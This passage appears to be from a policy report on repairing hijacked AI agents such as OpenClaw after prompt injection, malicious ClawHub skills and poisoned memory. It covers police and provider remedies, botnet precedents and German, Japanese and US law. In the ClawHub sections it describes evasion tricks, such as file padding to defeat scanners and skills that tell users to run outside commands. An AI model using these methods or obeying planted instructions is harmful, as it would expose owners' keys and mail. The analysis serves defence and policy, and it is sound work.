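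A takedown would also leave altered settings and stolen keys unchanged, much as BADBOX still runs on picture frames in Germany. An agent set to forward invoices to a certain email address would keep doing so without further orders.

### Repairing an agent from outside

Police need access to a device to repair it remotely, and in each of the four operations the FBI used the attackers' way in. The KV, Moobot and PlugX malware accepted commands from anyone who could communicate with it. For the TP-Link routers, the FBI used the same access method as the GRU, according to iTnews. The PlugX method even reached PCs behind home routers, because the infected PCs initiated the contact.

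Police could do something similar with an agent that fetches orders from a seized web address. They could leave an instruction there telling the agent to remove the attacker's text and the malicious skill. In effect, the police would be sending a prompt injection. The result would be much less predictable than that of PlugX's delete command, which performs the same steps on every PC. A model can carry out the same instruction in different ways, and Zhang and colleagues found that agents reworded the worm's text as they passed it on. One agent might delete only the malicious line, another might delete the owner's notes as well, and a third might recognise the instruction as an injection and refuse. Testing could show how often each model followed the instruction correctly, but couldn't guarantee that a particular household's agent would.

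Without such an address, police would have to break in through a known flaw. This would work on few agents, because only about 3% of the exposed ones in *ASTELD*'s count were directly exploitable, and an agent on a home laptop is usually not exposed.

The next difficulty is deciding what to change. The TP-Link operation is the closest precedent, because the attackers had altered settings and left no malware. But a DNS setting is a short entry, and the ISP can supply a safe value. An agent's instruction file and memory contain months of the owner's preferences in ordinary sentences, and no outsider has a clean copy. Deleting both files would remove the attacker's text along with everything the agent had recorded about its user, and the owner could not recover that information unless the repair first saved a copy.

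Removing only the malicious sentence from an agent's file requires searching a file that may also mention the owner's health, debts or family. In the KV and PlugX cases, the FBI assured the court that it would not collect the content of people's files. It could keep that promise with agents by searching on the owner's machine for the exact words of a known attack and sending back only whether it had found them. This search would miss any copy that an agent had reworded.

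Some narrower repairs look feasible. A malicious skill installed by thousands of people has the same name and files on each machine, and OpenClaw keeps its working files in one folder. A command could move the skill to a separate folder where the agent would not load it, and leave the owner a note on how to restore it. This would be about as limited and reversible as the router repairs. Testing would take more work, because people run the agent on Windows, Macs and rented servers with different add-ons, while the FBI had to test only a handful of router models.

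Even a perfect repair of the agent would leave any stolen keys working. Similarly, the 2026 router operation stopped the GRU from collecting more passwords but could not take back those already stolen. The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement listed four steps for owners, all concerning the router, although the FBI published further advice separately.

Legal powers for police takedowns and remote repair are expanding. A 2026 bill in Germany's Bundestag would let the federal police redirect traffic and read, delete or change dangerous data on computer systems. But police would still need a way to access those systems. If a hijacked agent takes no orders from a server, they have no server to seize or use to repair the agent.

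## Repair by software makers, AI companies and hosting firms

Provider repair is a change that a company behind an AI agent makes, within its own service or through the product's normal updates, to stop or remove a hijack. These companies often already have access, whereas police have to find a way into a device before they can repair it. An AI company controls the servers its own agents run on, a marketplace decides which skills it offers, and a hosting firm can switch off any server it rents out.

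Software makers, AI companies and hosting firms can make repairs in five main ways: updating the software automatically, withdrawing a malicious add-on, cancelling keys and tokens, suspending an account, and shutting down a rented server. The table shows what each method can do for three kinds of agent. Nobody has tested these combinations, so the entries are inferred from where each kind of hijack is located.

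| Repair | Provider-run agent | Self-hosted agent calling a company's model | Self-hosted agent with a local open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic update | Closes the flaw for every account at once; altered memory stays unless the company also clears it | Closes the flaw if the owner's copy installs the update; malware, altered files and stolen keys stay | Same as for a company's model |
| Withdrawal of a malicious skill | Can remove the skill from every account | Stops new installations; installed copies stay | Same as for a company's model |
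| Cancelling keys and tokens | Ends the attacker's use of stolen tokens | Ends the attacker's use of the model key, and stops the agent until the owner gets a new one | No model key to cancel; mail and other services can cancel theirs |
| Suspension of the account | Stops the agent; altered memory takes effect again when the account returns | Stops the agent until the owner switches to another model; malware keeps running | No model account to suspend |
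| Shutdown of a rented server | Does not apply | Stops the agent and any malware on that server; erasing the disk removes both; stolen keys still work | Same as for a company's model |

Only the provider-run agent could be almost fully repaired without its owner. If the AI company keeps earlier versions of the agent's memory, it could restore one from before the hijack, and the owner would not have to choose between deleting everything and searching for a malicious sentence. The companies that issued tokens for other services would still need to cancel them.

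### OpenClaw's updates

OpenClaw's developers have published fixes frequently. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) counted 602 security advisories for the program between January 31 and May 15, 2026, nearly six a day, and traced 472 of them to a specific change in the code. Getting the fixes onto people's machines is harder. According to a VentureBeat article reposted by Claw Times, OpenClaw has no central kill switch and no way to patch all copies at once, so administrators have to update each copy by hand, and most had not done so.

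There appears to be no public record of which OpenClaw versions people run from month to month. The nearest substitute is the number of exposed agents open to a known attack:

| Count | Exposed agents or addresses | Open to a known attack | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecurityScorecard, February 9 | 28,663 | 12,812 | 45% |
| SecurityScorecard, a later reading | 42,900 | 15,200 | 35% |
| *ASTELD*, August | more than 500,000 | more than 15,000 | about 3% |

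Techzine reported that version 2026.1.29, released on January 29, fixed the flaws SecurityScorecard was looking for. Eleven days later, almost half of the exposed addresses were still vulnerable. The true figure may have been higher, because SiliconANGLE also gave the exploitable share as 63%, though that does not match its own totals. The two SecurityScorecard readings come from one live count, which is refreshed every 15 minutes, according to the security company Penligent. *ASTELD* counted differently, so its row is only roughly comparable.

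The number of vulnerable agents hardly changed, but their share of all agents fell steeply. One explanation is that few owners updated while many new owners installed a current version. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in Ollama, a free program that runs open models on the owner's machine, including models used by agents. The study scanned the internet every day from February 2025 to February 2026 for copies of Ollama that answered requests from strangers.

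A fall in the share of outdated copies doesn't necessarily mean that owners are patching them. For one flaw, which let attackers bypass the login check, the share of copies older than the fix fell from 61% to 41% in two months. The researchers also tracked individual addresses that started with an outdated version, for five flaws. By the end of the study, only 0.43% to 2.90% of them had upgraded, depending on the flaw, while 30% to 65% had disappeared. For each flaw, another 882 to 1,796 addresses first appeared with a version that was already out of date.

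These rates probably understate how many owners upgraded, because an owner who moved to a new server with a current version, or who updated and closed the port, counts as having disappeared. But even several times the measured rate would be a poor result, and Ollama's owners, like OpenClaw's, had chosen to install the program themselves.

A scanner could use another flaw to measure OpenClaw's update rate directly. GCVE's *CVE-2026-41335* (2026) reports that the control page revealed its version number to outsiders before version 2026.3.31. The fix hides the number, so any exposed agent that still shows it is running an older release. Counting those agents every week and following each address would show how many are updated and how many disappear from the scan.

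### Removing skills from ClawHub

A marketplace can withdraw a skill without help from agent owners, and ClawHub has withdrawn many. The early ones came from few publishers. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by February 5 the security team Antiy CERT had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. Banning those accounts would have dealt with all of these skills, but a banned publisher could start again with another week-old account.

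That month OpenClaw began scanning every skill with VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that checks files for malware. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026), ClawHub computes a fingerprint of each skill, looks it up in VirusTotal's database, and uploads the skill for analysis if there is no match. VPN Central's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills* reports that ClawHub can approve harmless skills automatically, shows a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also rescans active skills daily, in case an update makes a harmless skill malicious.

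The best evidence on removal comes from *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026), which examined all 66,157 skills on ClawHub on April 20 and confirmed that 627 were malicious. On July 15, only 23 of these were still identifiable there, and all 23 were labelled malicious or suspicious. Some publishers may have taken down their own skills, but every malicious skill from the two largest publishers was gone, which suggests bans. The study does not show how quickly ClawHub acted, since a skill could have stayed up for a day or for most of the three months.

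Malicious skills also got past the scanners. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) describes an attack that involves registering skill names that AI models tend to invent when a user asks for a skill. ClawHub argued in a May 16 reply that registering such a name was not enough, because its automated reviews and download blocks would stop a malicious release. According to Unit 42, one account published two skills on May 17 that told users to run a command from an outside web page, the same trick that over 300 skills had used in the first wave. ClawHub's automated checks passed one and gave no verdict on the other. A third skill had 22 megabytes of padding in one file, which made it too large for many scanners to read. Unit 42 found five unblocked malicious skills between February and May, and OpenClaw deleted them all and banned the accounts once it learned of them.

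*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared ClawHub's three scanners on the 61,990 skills that all of them had checked. The scanners disagreed on 23,702, or 38%. Two reviewers then judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The best scanner had flagged 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought deserved a human look, and the worst 22%. These results show that ClawHub's operators cannot safely delete skills based on one scanner alone. The figures don't measure how much malware ClawHub misses, because skills that deserve a human look are a much broader category than malware and the reviewers could sample only from 276 skills with complete files.

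Deleting a skill from the marketplace does not repair the machines of people who already installed it, which is the bigger problem. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 607 of them (86%) contained instructions for the user or the agent to install something else first. That second program does the harm and remains after the skill is removed. According to Unit 42, some early skills also created a scheduled task that kept the attacker connected afterward. Other skills need no extra program. One financial adviser skill fetched its product list from the publisher's website at every use, so the publisher could change the agent's recommendations at any time.

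Copies of malicious skills can also survive on other sites. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills use external websites to hide in plain sight* reported that OpenClaw's GitHub repository kept serving them after OpenSourceMalware's researchers had raised the issue several times.

The measures OpenClaw has announced all apply to the marketplace. There is no sign that ClawHub has told users when a skill they installed turned out to be malicious, although doing so may be the most useful step it could take. OpenClaw could also check an agent's installed skills against ClawHub's block list each time the agent starts, and disable any match. This would reach laptops that scanners cannot detect, unless the malware had already tampered with the check.

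### Keys, accounts and rented servers

Many companies have to help cancel stolen keys, because each can cancel only the keys it issued. BeyondMachines lists what an attacker can find on a machine running OpenClaw: API keys and access tokens, keys for logging in to other servers, browser profiles, password manager databases, cryptocurrency wallets, and open sessions on WhatsApp, Telegram and Discord. An AI company can cancel its key in seconds, but nobody can cancel the key to a cryptocurrency wallet, so the owner has to move the money before the attacker takes it.

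An attacker can stay connected even after the owner correctly cancels a stolen token. Before version 2026.3.31, OpenClaw did not end open sessions when an owner replaced a device's token, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-41356* (2026), so an attacker already connected with the old token kept access. The entry records no known exploitation, but an owner who had followed the standard advice would have had good reason to think the attacker was gone.

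No AI company appears to have published how many of its customers' agents it found hijacked or how many it suspended. In the closest published case, the accounts belonged to the attackers. Hackers whom Google tracks as UNC2814 sent orders to their malware through Google Sheets to make the traffic look like ordinary office work. Google shut down the hackers' cloud projects, disabled their accounts and withdrew their access to the Sheets interface.

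Police can't seize a command channel that uses an account on a shared online service, but the company that runs the service can close that account without affecting the others. A mail company could likewise close an address that receives files from hijacked agents.

Hosting firms have reported just as little about OpenClaw, but a few of them could reach a large share of the exposed agents. In CyberDesserts' March count, about half of these agents ran on Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. Xu and colleagues found a similar concentration for Ollama, with ten hosting firms accounting for 47% of exposure over the year. They recommend that these firms detect exposed copies and alert the customers running them.

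A single round of alerts would achieve little. Of the Ollama addresses that Xu and colleagues saw, 26% appeared on only one day, and the median was five days. An outside organisation that compiled a list of addresses each month and alerted their users would mostly be writing to people who no longer used them. A hosting firm could instead check each new server as it comes online, and it knows who rented an address on any given day. Phone calls would be best kept for the 10% of addresses that stayed visible for 90 days or more.

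Some evidence suggests that hosting firms can be slow to deal with attackers' servers too. Unit 42 found that a server used to deliver password-stealing software in the first wave of malicious skills was still active more than three months after researchers publicly identified it.

### Google and the 1.3 million TV boxes

Google's action against the XCPE botnet in late October 2026, announced on November 2, is the largest recent test of what one company can do. XCPE was a backdoor in more than 1.3 million Android devices, mostly TV set-top boxes. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) concludes with high confidence that the boxes' maker, Videostrong Technology of China, installed the backdoor and sold access to criminals. The criminals used the boxes for advertising fraud and rented out the owners' internet connections to strangers.

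Google could take some steps on its own. Because it licenses the certified version of Android, it could ban Videostrong from making certified devices or supplying software to other certified makers. It also tightened its firmware checks. Krebs (2026) explains in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* that Videostrong had got past Google's tests by loading the malware just after the customer first switched the box on, and that Google has since closed that gap.

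Google needed legal action and help from Japan's National Police Agency and five companies to cut off the criminals (Zorz, 2026, *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it*). It took down the domains and servers that controlled the boxes, along with the command domains of more than a dozen other malware families that Videostrong's customers had loaded onto them. Because those families also spread in other ways, Google estimates that the action cut criminals off from at least 10 million more devices. This figure is a forecast, and nobody has yet published a measurement of how many devices stayed cut off.

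Google could not remove the backdoor. The Hacker News' *Google Disrupts 1.3 Million-Device Android Botnet* (2026) reports that the backdoor is still on the boxes and that owners can't remove it. According to Zorz, the main component reinstalls itself from a protected part of the device's storage after every restart. It also switches off Google Play Protect, the Android feature that checks apps for malware. New firmware might help, as it did for a Japanese Wi-Fi router, but firmware normally comes from the maker, which in this case planted the backdoor.

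That leaves owners with the same problem as the German households that had BADBOX. The security company TrendAI counted 1,472,554 infected devices of 206 models between June and October, including roughly 26,000 to 42,000 each in the United States, Germany, Britain, Australia and Canada. Synthient, another partner, published 182 model names but warns that a model name alone does not prove a box is infected.

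Two earlier cases show that what a software maker can repair depends on where the compromise resides. In January 2026 Google moved against IPIDEA, a network that sold access to people's connections through compromised apps. Android Central's *Google takes down an invisible network* reported that this freed about nine million Android devices and that hundreds of apps had been removed. The BadBox 2.0 botnet, by contrast, ran on devices that lack Google's security protections. Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) put it at over 10 million uncertified devices, which run the open-source version of Android.

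An AI company has more control over its own agents than Google had over the TV boxes, because it holds their software and memory. OpenClaw on a laptop is more like the uncertified devices. The agent has full system access, so malware installed with a skill can get the same access and switch off updates, as XCPE switched off Play Protect.

### Acting on millions of users at once

An AI company can clear a known malicious instruction from every account in one operation, while an ISP has to persuade households one at a time. The AI company can also put a warning on the screen where users give the agent orders. Users have less reason to suspect a scam there than in an email, and they may be more likely to read the warning. In the first Mirai trial, most quarantined customers had read the notice that blocked their way, but most emailed customers had not read theirs.

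One argument against suspending accounts is that it can harm people whose agents were never hijacked. Irarrázaval's agent resisted every attack and still lost its mail account for three days. Someone could disable a rival's agent by sending it enough suspicious email to get its account suspended. Suspension also does more damage as people hand more of their affairs to agents. A small business whose agent answers customers and sends invoices would lose more from three days of suspension than a household loses when a camera goes offline.

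Detection errors make this worse. In the earlier example of ten million users, suspending every flagged agent would hurt more innocent users than it would help.

Instead of suspending a flagged agent, a company could let it go on reading and answering questions but hold back its outgoing mail, payments and commands, and ask the owner whether they had requested the action in question. The owner knows what they wanted, which detectors can only infer. A false alarm would then mean answering one question rather than going days without an agent. But if the questions come too often, people will approve them without reading. An agent that reads twenty texts a day, with a 1% false-alarm rate per text, would interrupt its owner every five or six days, which is probably too often for careful answers. Full suspension would make more sense for the few cases with strong evidence, such as an exact match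 with a known attack and a sign that the agent obeyed it.

Self-hosted agents remain the weak point. If one model company suspends an owner's account, the owner can switch to another company's key or a local model and keep using the same altered instruction file. An owner who has received no explanation will probably do so. The new company would then have to detect the hijack from scratch, unless the first company had told the owner which file to repair.

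## What the law allows at each step

An AI company can suspend a customer's agent under its own terms of service. Most other participants in a cleanup need a statute or a court order, because guessing a stranger's password, looking up who used an internet address or changing a file on somebody's laptop would normally be illegal. Japan, Germany and the United States have created exceptions for botnets, mostly for routers and infected PCs. These exceptions fit agents less well, because an agent's memory may hold months of private mail, including messages from people who never chose to use an agent, while a router holds little about its owner.

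### Scanning and guessing passwords

Japan's law on unauthorised computer access makes it an offence to log in to a protected machine over a network with someone else's password. NICT would therefore have broken the law every time one of its test logins for NOTICE succeeded. In 2018 parliament amended the act that governs NICT so that these logins would not count as unauthorised access. The communications minister must approve NICT's plan, and NICT may enter only passwords that fail a published standard, for example because they have fewer than eight characters or attackers have already used them. An amendment of December 2023 made this temporary permission permanent.

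The exception would probably also cover an agent's control page with a weak password. But logging in to an agent may show the owner's conversations, whereas a router login shows the router's settings. Checking only whether the page requires a password or token would be safer, and it needs no exception because a page open to anyone has no protection to break through.

Germany's BSI has a narrower power. The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der NIS-2-Richtlinie* (2025) rewrote the agency's governing law, and section 15 now lets the BSI send queries to publicly reachable systems to find known vulnerabilities and poor protection. The section does not mention logins. If a query picks up anything covered by the constitutional secrecy of telecommunications, the BSI may pass it to certain other authorities in serious cases and must otherwise delete it at once. This would rarely happen with a router,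 but an unprotected agent might show a private message as soon as its page loads.

A new law gives the BSI a way to learn about hijacked agents without scanning. The Bundestag adopted it in mid-November 2026, according to *Germany reinforces cyber-attack defence* (2026), and dpa-AFX's *Bundesrat stimmt neuen Befugnissen zur Cyberabwehr zu* (2026) reported on November 20 that the Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, had also approved it. It takes effect the day after its official publication. The details here come from the draft that the federal government introduced in June, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026).

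The draft lets the BSI require telecoms companies and digital services to hand over technical information that points to malicious activity, vulnerabilities or current threats. Companies must supply what they already have, as far as this is technically possible and economically reasonable, and the BSI must delete it within 24 months. The provision doesn't require companies to count hijacked accounts, but if an AI company had already done so for Germany, the BSI could probably demand the number, which would be the first national figure of its kind.

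### Tracing and warning the owner

Japan's constitution protects the secrecy of communications, and its telecoms law makes violating it a crime. The protection covers who communicated, when and from which address, as well as the content. An ISP that looks up which customer had an address at a given time is using protected information, even if it only wants to warn that customer. Industry guidelines treat such a lookup as justified when it is needed to deal with an attack. The 2018 reform also allowed the minister to certify a body to pass information about attack sources between telecoms companies, and ICT-ISAC took on that role. But no law requires ISPs to join NOTICE, so some vulnerable customers are never warned.

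In the European Union, an internet address that an ISP can match to a customer is personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) accepts network security as a legitimate reason to process such data, and its preamble mentions computer emergency response teams and telecoms providers. Limits on how long ISPs can keep records are a greater problem. The EU's older telecoms privacy directive requires ISPs to erase or anonymise connection records once they no longer need them, with exceptions for purposes such as billing. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted that an ISP could keep address records for seven days to deal with faults and abuse. If an ISP keeps records for only a week, a monthly cycle like NOTICE's would fail for every customer whose address changes.

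German law also obliges ISPs to warn. An ISP that learns of a disruption coming from a customer's system has to tell the customer and, where reasonable, point out tools for finding and removing the cause. The 2026 law extends this to digital services, a category that very probably includes AI companies. According to the Bundesregierung's draft, the duties are as follows:

- If a service learns of a disruption that comes from one of its services through a user's use of it, the service must notify that user without delay, provided it knows who the user is.
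- If the BSI tells a service about a specific danger that comes from a user's use of the service or affects it, the service must pass the warning on, along with the BSI's advice.
- If a service discovers such a danger by itself, it may notify the user but does not have to.

An AI company that finds one of its own agents sending out stolen mail would probably fall under the first duty. A self-hosted agent is harder to classify, because the disruption comes from a program on the owner's machine and the company only supplies the model. The company could then choose whether to warn, unless the BSI had notified it of the danger, which would make the warning compulsory. Sending that notice would take the BSI little effort once it knew of the attack.

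Germany's warning duty is less certain to bind a company whose European headquarters are in Ireland. EU law generally leaves the regulation of online services to the country where they are established, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that other member states cannot impose general duties on them. Data protection rules are outside that principle, so the German government could argue that its warning duty is too. Until a court decides, the largest AI companies may be able to choose whether to comply.

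To find a poisoned memory in an agent, an AI company has to process text that includes other people's letters. An automatic search for the words of a known attack is fairly easy to defend as a security measure. Having staff read every session that an unreliable detector flags is harder to defend. In the earlier example of ten million users, staff would read the private material of 99,000 people whose agents were clean. A company that reports a hijack to an ISP or a national response team need give only the account or address, the time and the name of the attack, and can leave out the text that set off the alarm.

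### Blocking and redirecting traffic

When Germany redirected BADBOX traffic in 2024, the BSI relied on section 7c of its governing law, which covered only ISPs with more than 100,000 customers. In October 2025, the BSI asked the Bundestag to remove this threshold from a draft law because it left out regional ISPs and did not allow protection across the whole country. The version that the Bundestag passed on November 13, 2025 has no such threshold. The power, now in section 16, covers any provider of public telecoms services that is technically able to comply and can reasonably bear the cost.

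The BSI may use section 16 against a considerable danger, for instance when attackers have gained access to a large number of users' systems. It has to consult the telecoms regulator first. A company can challenge the order in court but has to obey it in the meantime. The BSI may use the redirected data to learn about malware and store it for up to three months. Every year it has to tell the federal data protection commissioner how many redirections it ordered.

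The 2026 law broadens these powers. The German government's draft lengthens storage from three months to 24. It lets the BSI keep a list of the domain names and addresses belonging to one source of attacks, and update it as the attackers move. The BSI could also order domain registries to change a domain's records, and order cloud and data-centre companies to block or redirect traffic. The power over cloud and data-centre companies is the most useful for AI agents, because so many exposed agents run on rented servers that a household's ISP cannot cut off. Federal police get a similar power, and companies that ignore their orders risk fines of up to 500,000 euros.

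Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry's association, argued in a July position paper that the BSI should interfere with domain names only in exceptional cases, and that every order should be clearly limited, proportionate and open to court review. Overly broad orders are a real risk with agents, because an attacker may place instructions on a page of a large, legitimate website. Redirecting the whole domain would then cut off everyone who uses the site.

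Redirection could also give the government people's private mail. An infected camera that contacts a sinkhole sends little more than a request for orders, but a hijacked agent may be sending its owner's documents, which would then go to the BSI instead of the attacker. A sinkhole can avoid this by logging the attempt and refusing the rest of the connection. The German provisions limit what the BSI may do with redirected data but don't expressly require it to refuse the data.

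The main limit on quarantine is the EU's 2015 open-internet regulation. It bars ISPs from blocking or slowing particular content, applications or services except to comply with the law, handle exceptional congestion, or protect the security of their network, the services on it or their customers' devices. Even then, the measure may go no further and last no longer than necessary.

A household with a hijacked laptop falls within the security exception, because the regulation explicitly covers customers' devices. The Dutch practice of holding some customers for up to 30 days is harder to justify under the limit of "no longer than necessary", although customers could usually release themselves much earlier. An ISP that could stop the agent by blocking only the addresses of AI models would also find it hard to justify cutting off the whole household. Full disconnection works best, however, because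 losing the internet is what makes most people act, as the Mirai trials showed. An ISP would have an even weaker case for quarantining a customer whose agent is merely exposed.

The regulation binds companies that provide internet access. A hosting firm that shuts down a rented server, or an AI company that suspends an account, acts mainly under its contract with the customer.

### One American warrant for a whole botnet

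Until December 2016, an American federal judge could generally approve a search only within the judge's own district, one of 94, so searching a botnet with victims across the country could require dozens of warrant applications. In March 2015, after a public comment period, the Advisory Committee on Criminal Rules (2015), which drafts changes to federal criminal procedure, recommended a new rule for remote searches. The Supreme Court sent the rule to Congress on April 28, 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service (2016). Congress did not block it, and it took effect that December.

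Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the *Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure* applies to botnets. It lets a judge in any district where activities related to the crime may have occurred approve remote access to computers elsewhere. The computers must have been "damaged without authorization" in violation of a particular section of the federal computer crime law, and they must be "located in five or more districts".

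In the KV botnet case, the FBI argued that the malware had damaged the routers by impairing their integrity, and that the hackers had made them instruments of crime, which the government may seize. Although the routers stayed where they were, the FBI counted deleting the malware and blocking the hackers as a seizure because these steps interfered with the owners' control of their property. It acknowledged that the owners were innocent, and cited a 1978 Supreme Court decision that police may search the property of people they do not suspect.

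Google, civil liberties groups and others objected to the rule from the start. One objection is that a single judge can approve searches of devices in thousands of homes, although the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires a warrant to describe particularly what police may search. The committee replied that its amendment settled only which judge may issue the warrant, and left such constitutional questions to the courts. The KV warrant illustrates the problem because it described its targets mostly as American routers that answered the botnet's own command, instead of listing them all.

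Another objection is that police may break victims' machines by searching them. In its report, the committee expected investigators to install software on victims' computers. In a second KV affidavit, the FBI stressed that it was asking only to delete malware and change settings, not to install software, and called this less invasive. The rule does not require this restraint.

The notice requirement is also weak. The amendment's text, reproduced in papers of the Advisory Committee on Criminal Rules (2015), requires officers only to make reasonable efforts to give the owner a copy of the warrant, by means reasonably likely to reach them. An email that the ISP forwards can satisfy this rule, though the Dutch trials suggest that many owners would never read it. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon introduced a bill to block the amendment, partly because Congress had never debated the change, but the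 bill did not pass.

### Would the rule cover a hijacked agent?

Whether this rule covers a repair depends on where the hijack resides. Under the computer crime law that the FBI cited, a computer is damaged if somebody corrupts its data or programs or makes them unavailable. Malware on the computer or a malicious skill would meet that definition. An attacker's sentence in the agent's memory very probably would too, because it changes data without permission. An instruction that steers the agent for one session and leaves nothing behind is a doubtful case. Stolen keys probably don't qualify, because copying a key harms its secrecy but leaves the computer unchanged. The theft is a crime under other provisions, but this rule would not cover repairing the owner's machine if nothing else had happened to it.

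The five-district condition is easy to meet for agents on home computers. It might not be for agents on rented servers, because it depends on where the computers are, not where their owners live. Ten thousand owners across the country may have agents in one company's data centre in Virginia. The FBI would then need an ordinary warrant from a judge in that district, which may be simpler, since it would deal with one company. If the data centre is abroad, the botnet rule gives no clear authority, and in the router case the FBI limited its changes to American devices.

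The biggest difference between cleaning up botnets and cleaning up agents is private mail. The FBI did not need to read any content in the KV botnet case, because its command returned only internet addresses and port numbers. In a hijacked agent, the attacker's instruction is content, stored as a sentence among the owner's notes. A court would have to let police read at least some of the agent's memory, or limit them to an automatic search for the exact words of a known attack.

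Reading the memory would also make it harder for police to delay telling owners about the operation. According to the FBI, the law allows a delay if early notice could do harm, such as seriously jeopardising an investigation. But if the warrant lets police seize stored electronic information, the judge must also find that the seizure is reasonably necessary. Police who copied thousands of agents' memories would have to justify both the copying and the delay. If they only deleted a skill with a known name, their request would look much more like those in the router cases.

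### Germany's new repair powers

German law now has two routes to remote repair. Under section 16 of the BSI Act, the BSI can order an ISP to send commands to affected systems to remove a named piece of malware, or can send the commands itself. The BSI needs the federal data protection commissioner's agreement, and its order must name the data the commands will access.

An order could identify a malicious skill that thousands of people have installed. It is less certain that an order could cover a poisoned memory. The BSI Act's definition of malware has traditionally included "routines and procedures" as well as programs, but it is hard to predict whether a court would apply that to a sentence in plain German. Each agent may also have reworded the sentence, so it might be impossible to specify in the order what should be removed. An ISP also can't ordinarily send commands to a laptop behind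 a customer's own router, which limits what an order could achieve in practice.

The second route is for the police. The German government's draft lets the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) read, delete or change data in a system that is the source of a danger, without the owner's knowledge. The BKA may do this when a serious danger can be averted only together with other countries, when an attack threatens federal authorities, or when an attack could affect Germany's foreign relations or defence. The data covered include malware and other attack tools, their control files, traces of the attack, and data that the attack targeted.

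That list seems to cover a sentence an attacker has planted in an agent's memory. It may also cover the whole memory file, because the attacker has arguably made the file a target by altering it. Police could then claim the power to read all of it. Another provision weighs against this broad reading because it requires police to take technical precautions, as far as possible, to confine themselves to the dangerous data. Police must also reverse their changes at the end if this is technically possible and compatible with the purpose.

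Stricter rules protect "private" systems, which the draft defines as those that a person uses privately and that can hold enough data to reveal essential parts of the person's life. A laptop with an agent on it closely fits this definition, and a privately rented server probably does too. Police can take a measure that would let them collect data from such a system without consent only if there is an urgent danger to something important, such as the systems of a large number of people. They also need a court order, but in an emergency they can act first and get the court's confirmation within three days.

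In Germany, both the application and the order must identify the connection or device that police will enter. The KV warrant could describe most of its targets by how they would be found. If German courts require each device to be named, police would have to list all the devices before cleaning 10,000 agents, while attackers move and addresses change.

The stricter rules apply only to measures that make it possible to collect data. Police who sent a command that deleted a named skill and sent back no data might argue that they needed no court order. If that argument succeeded, it would encourage them to choose the repair that reveals least about the owner, but no judge would review an operation that could still break thousands of people's agents.

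The BKA also gets the power to forbid someone to operate a system that poses a danger, with a fine of up to 500,000 euros for disobeying. In principle, it could use this power against owners who ignore every warning, if the danger falls within the BKA's tasks. But this would be a harsh way to treat a victim, and police would first have to find each owner and deliver the order.

*Aktive Cyberabwehr* (Schebitz, 2026) reports that Daniela Ludwig, a junior interior minister, defended the law by arguing that prevention alone was no longer enough and that AI made weaknesses faster to find and easier to attack. Bitkom agreed in November that the state needed to become more capable, but warned that such deep access to IT systems could create new security risks and heavy burdens for companies uninvolved in an attack. The draft partly answers the security concern by requiring police to protect their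 tools against misuse. Owners are supposed to learn of an intrusion afterwards, but police can postpone that notice. For up to 12 months, police can also forbid the company operating the system to tell those affected, and a court must approve any extension.

### Japan's active cyber defence law

In May 2025 Japan passed a law on what it calls active cyber defence, which goes beyond NOTICE's scans and warnings. Specially designated police officers may enter a computer used in an attack and disable the threat if the need is urgent and inaction could cause serious harm to people or property. The armed forces may do so in the gravest cases. An independent commission normally has to approve each operation in advance, and police must consult the foreign minister before acting against a computer abroad. The provisions on these operations must take effect within 18 months of the law's publication,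 by late November 2026.

The law is aimed at attacks on the state and essential services, such as power and transport. Widespread hijacking of household agents would qualify most easily if attackers used the agents against such targets. The case would be much weaker if the agents only leaked their owners' mail, however many were hijacked.

A second part of the law lets the government analyse communications that cross Japan's borders. To respect the secrecy of communications, it must automatically select technical data, such as internet addresses and commands to machines, and discard what people write to each other. This is easy with a botnet, because its commands don't look like personal messages. But an order to a hijacked agent can be an ordinary sentence in an email. If the software discards that sentence as correspondence, the government misses the attack, but if it keeps the sentence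 as a command, it might also keep many harmless emails that ask someone to do something.

### Why companies and foreign police cannot copy these operations

A security company that knows how to remove a malicious skill is not allowed to enter strangers' computers to do it. The US computer crime law exempts the lawfully authorised work of law enforcement agencies but not companies trying to help. German law separately punishes the unlawful deletion or alteration of other people's data. Courts help companies in other ways, as when Google obtained legal control of the domains behind the XCPE botnet. Such orders redirect a device's traffic but do not normally permit the company to alter the device.

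Getting the owner's consent in advance solves most of this problem. An AI company can write into its terms that it may disable malicious skills and restore an earlier memory in its own service. The maker of a self-hosted agent can ask at installation for permission to switch off, through updates, any skills that the marketplace later finds to be malicious. Nobody then needs a warrant, because the owner has agreed to the repair. The consent should be specific, because people who accept the removal of a malicious skill haven't necessarily agreed to let a company read or erase their agent's notes. Clear terms are also the only repair power here that works the same way in every country.

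Borders also limit what police can do. A warrant from a Texas judge gives the FBI no authority over a router in France, and changing that router without French agreement could violate French law and sovereignty. The Budapest Convention of 2001, the main international treaty on cybercrime, lets police access stored data in another member country without that country's permission only if the data are public or someone with lawful authority over them consents. This rule does not mention deleting data. This is why the French police and Sekoia offered other governments the method for removing PlugX, and each government had to decide under its own law whether to use it.

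Hijacked agents would be spread across several countries more often than hijacked routers are. A German owner's agent may run on a rented server in Finland and call a model in the United States. German police could order the owner to stop the agent, Finnish police could act on the server, and the American company could cut off the agent's access to the model, but none of them could lawfully do the whole repair alone.

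### What the EU requires of software makers

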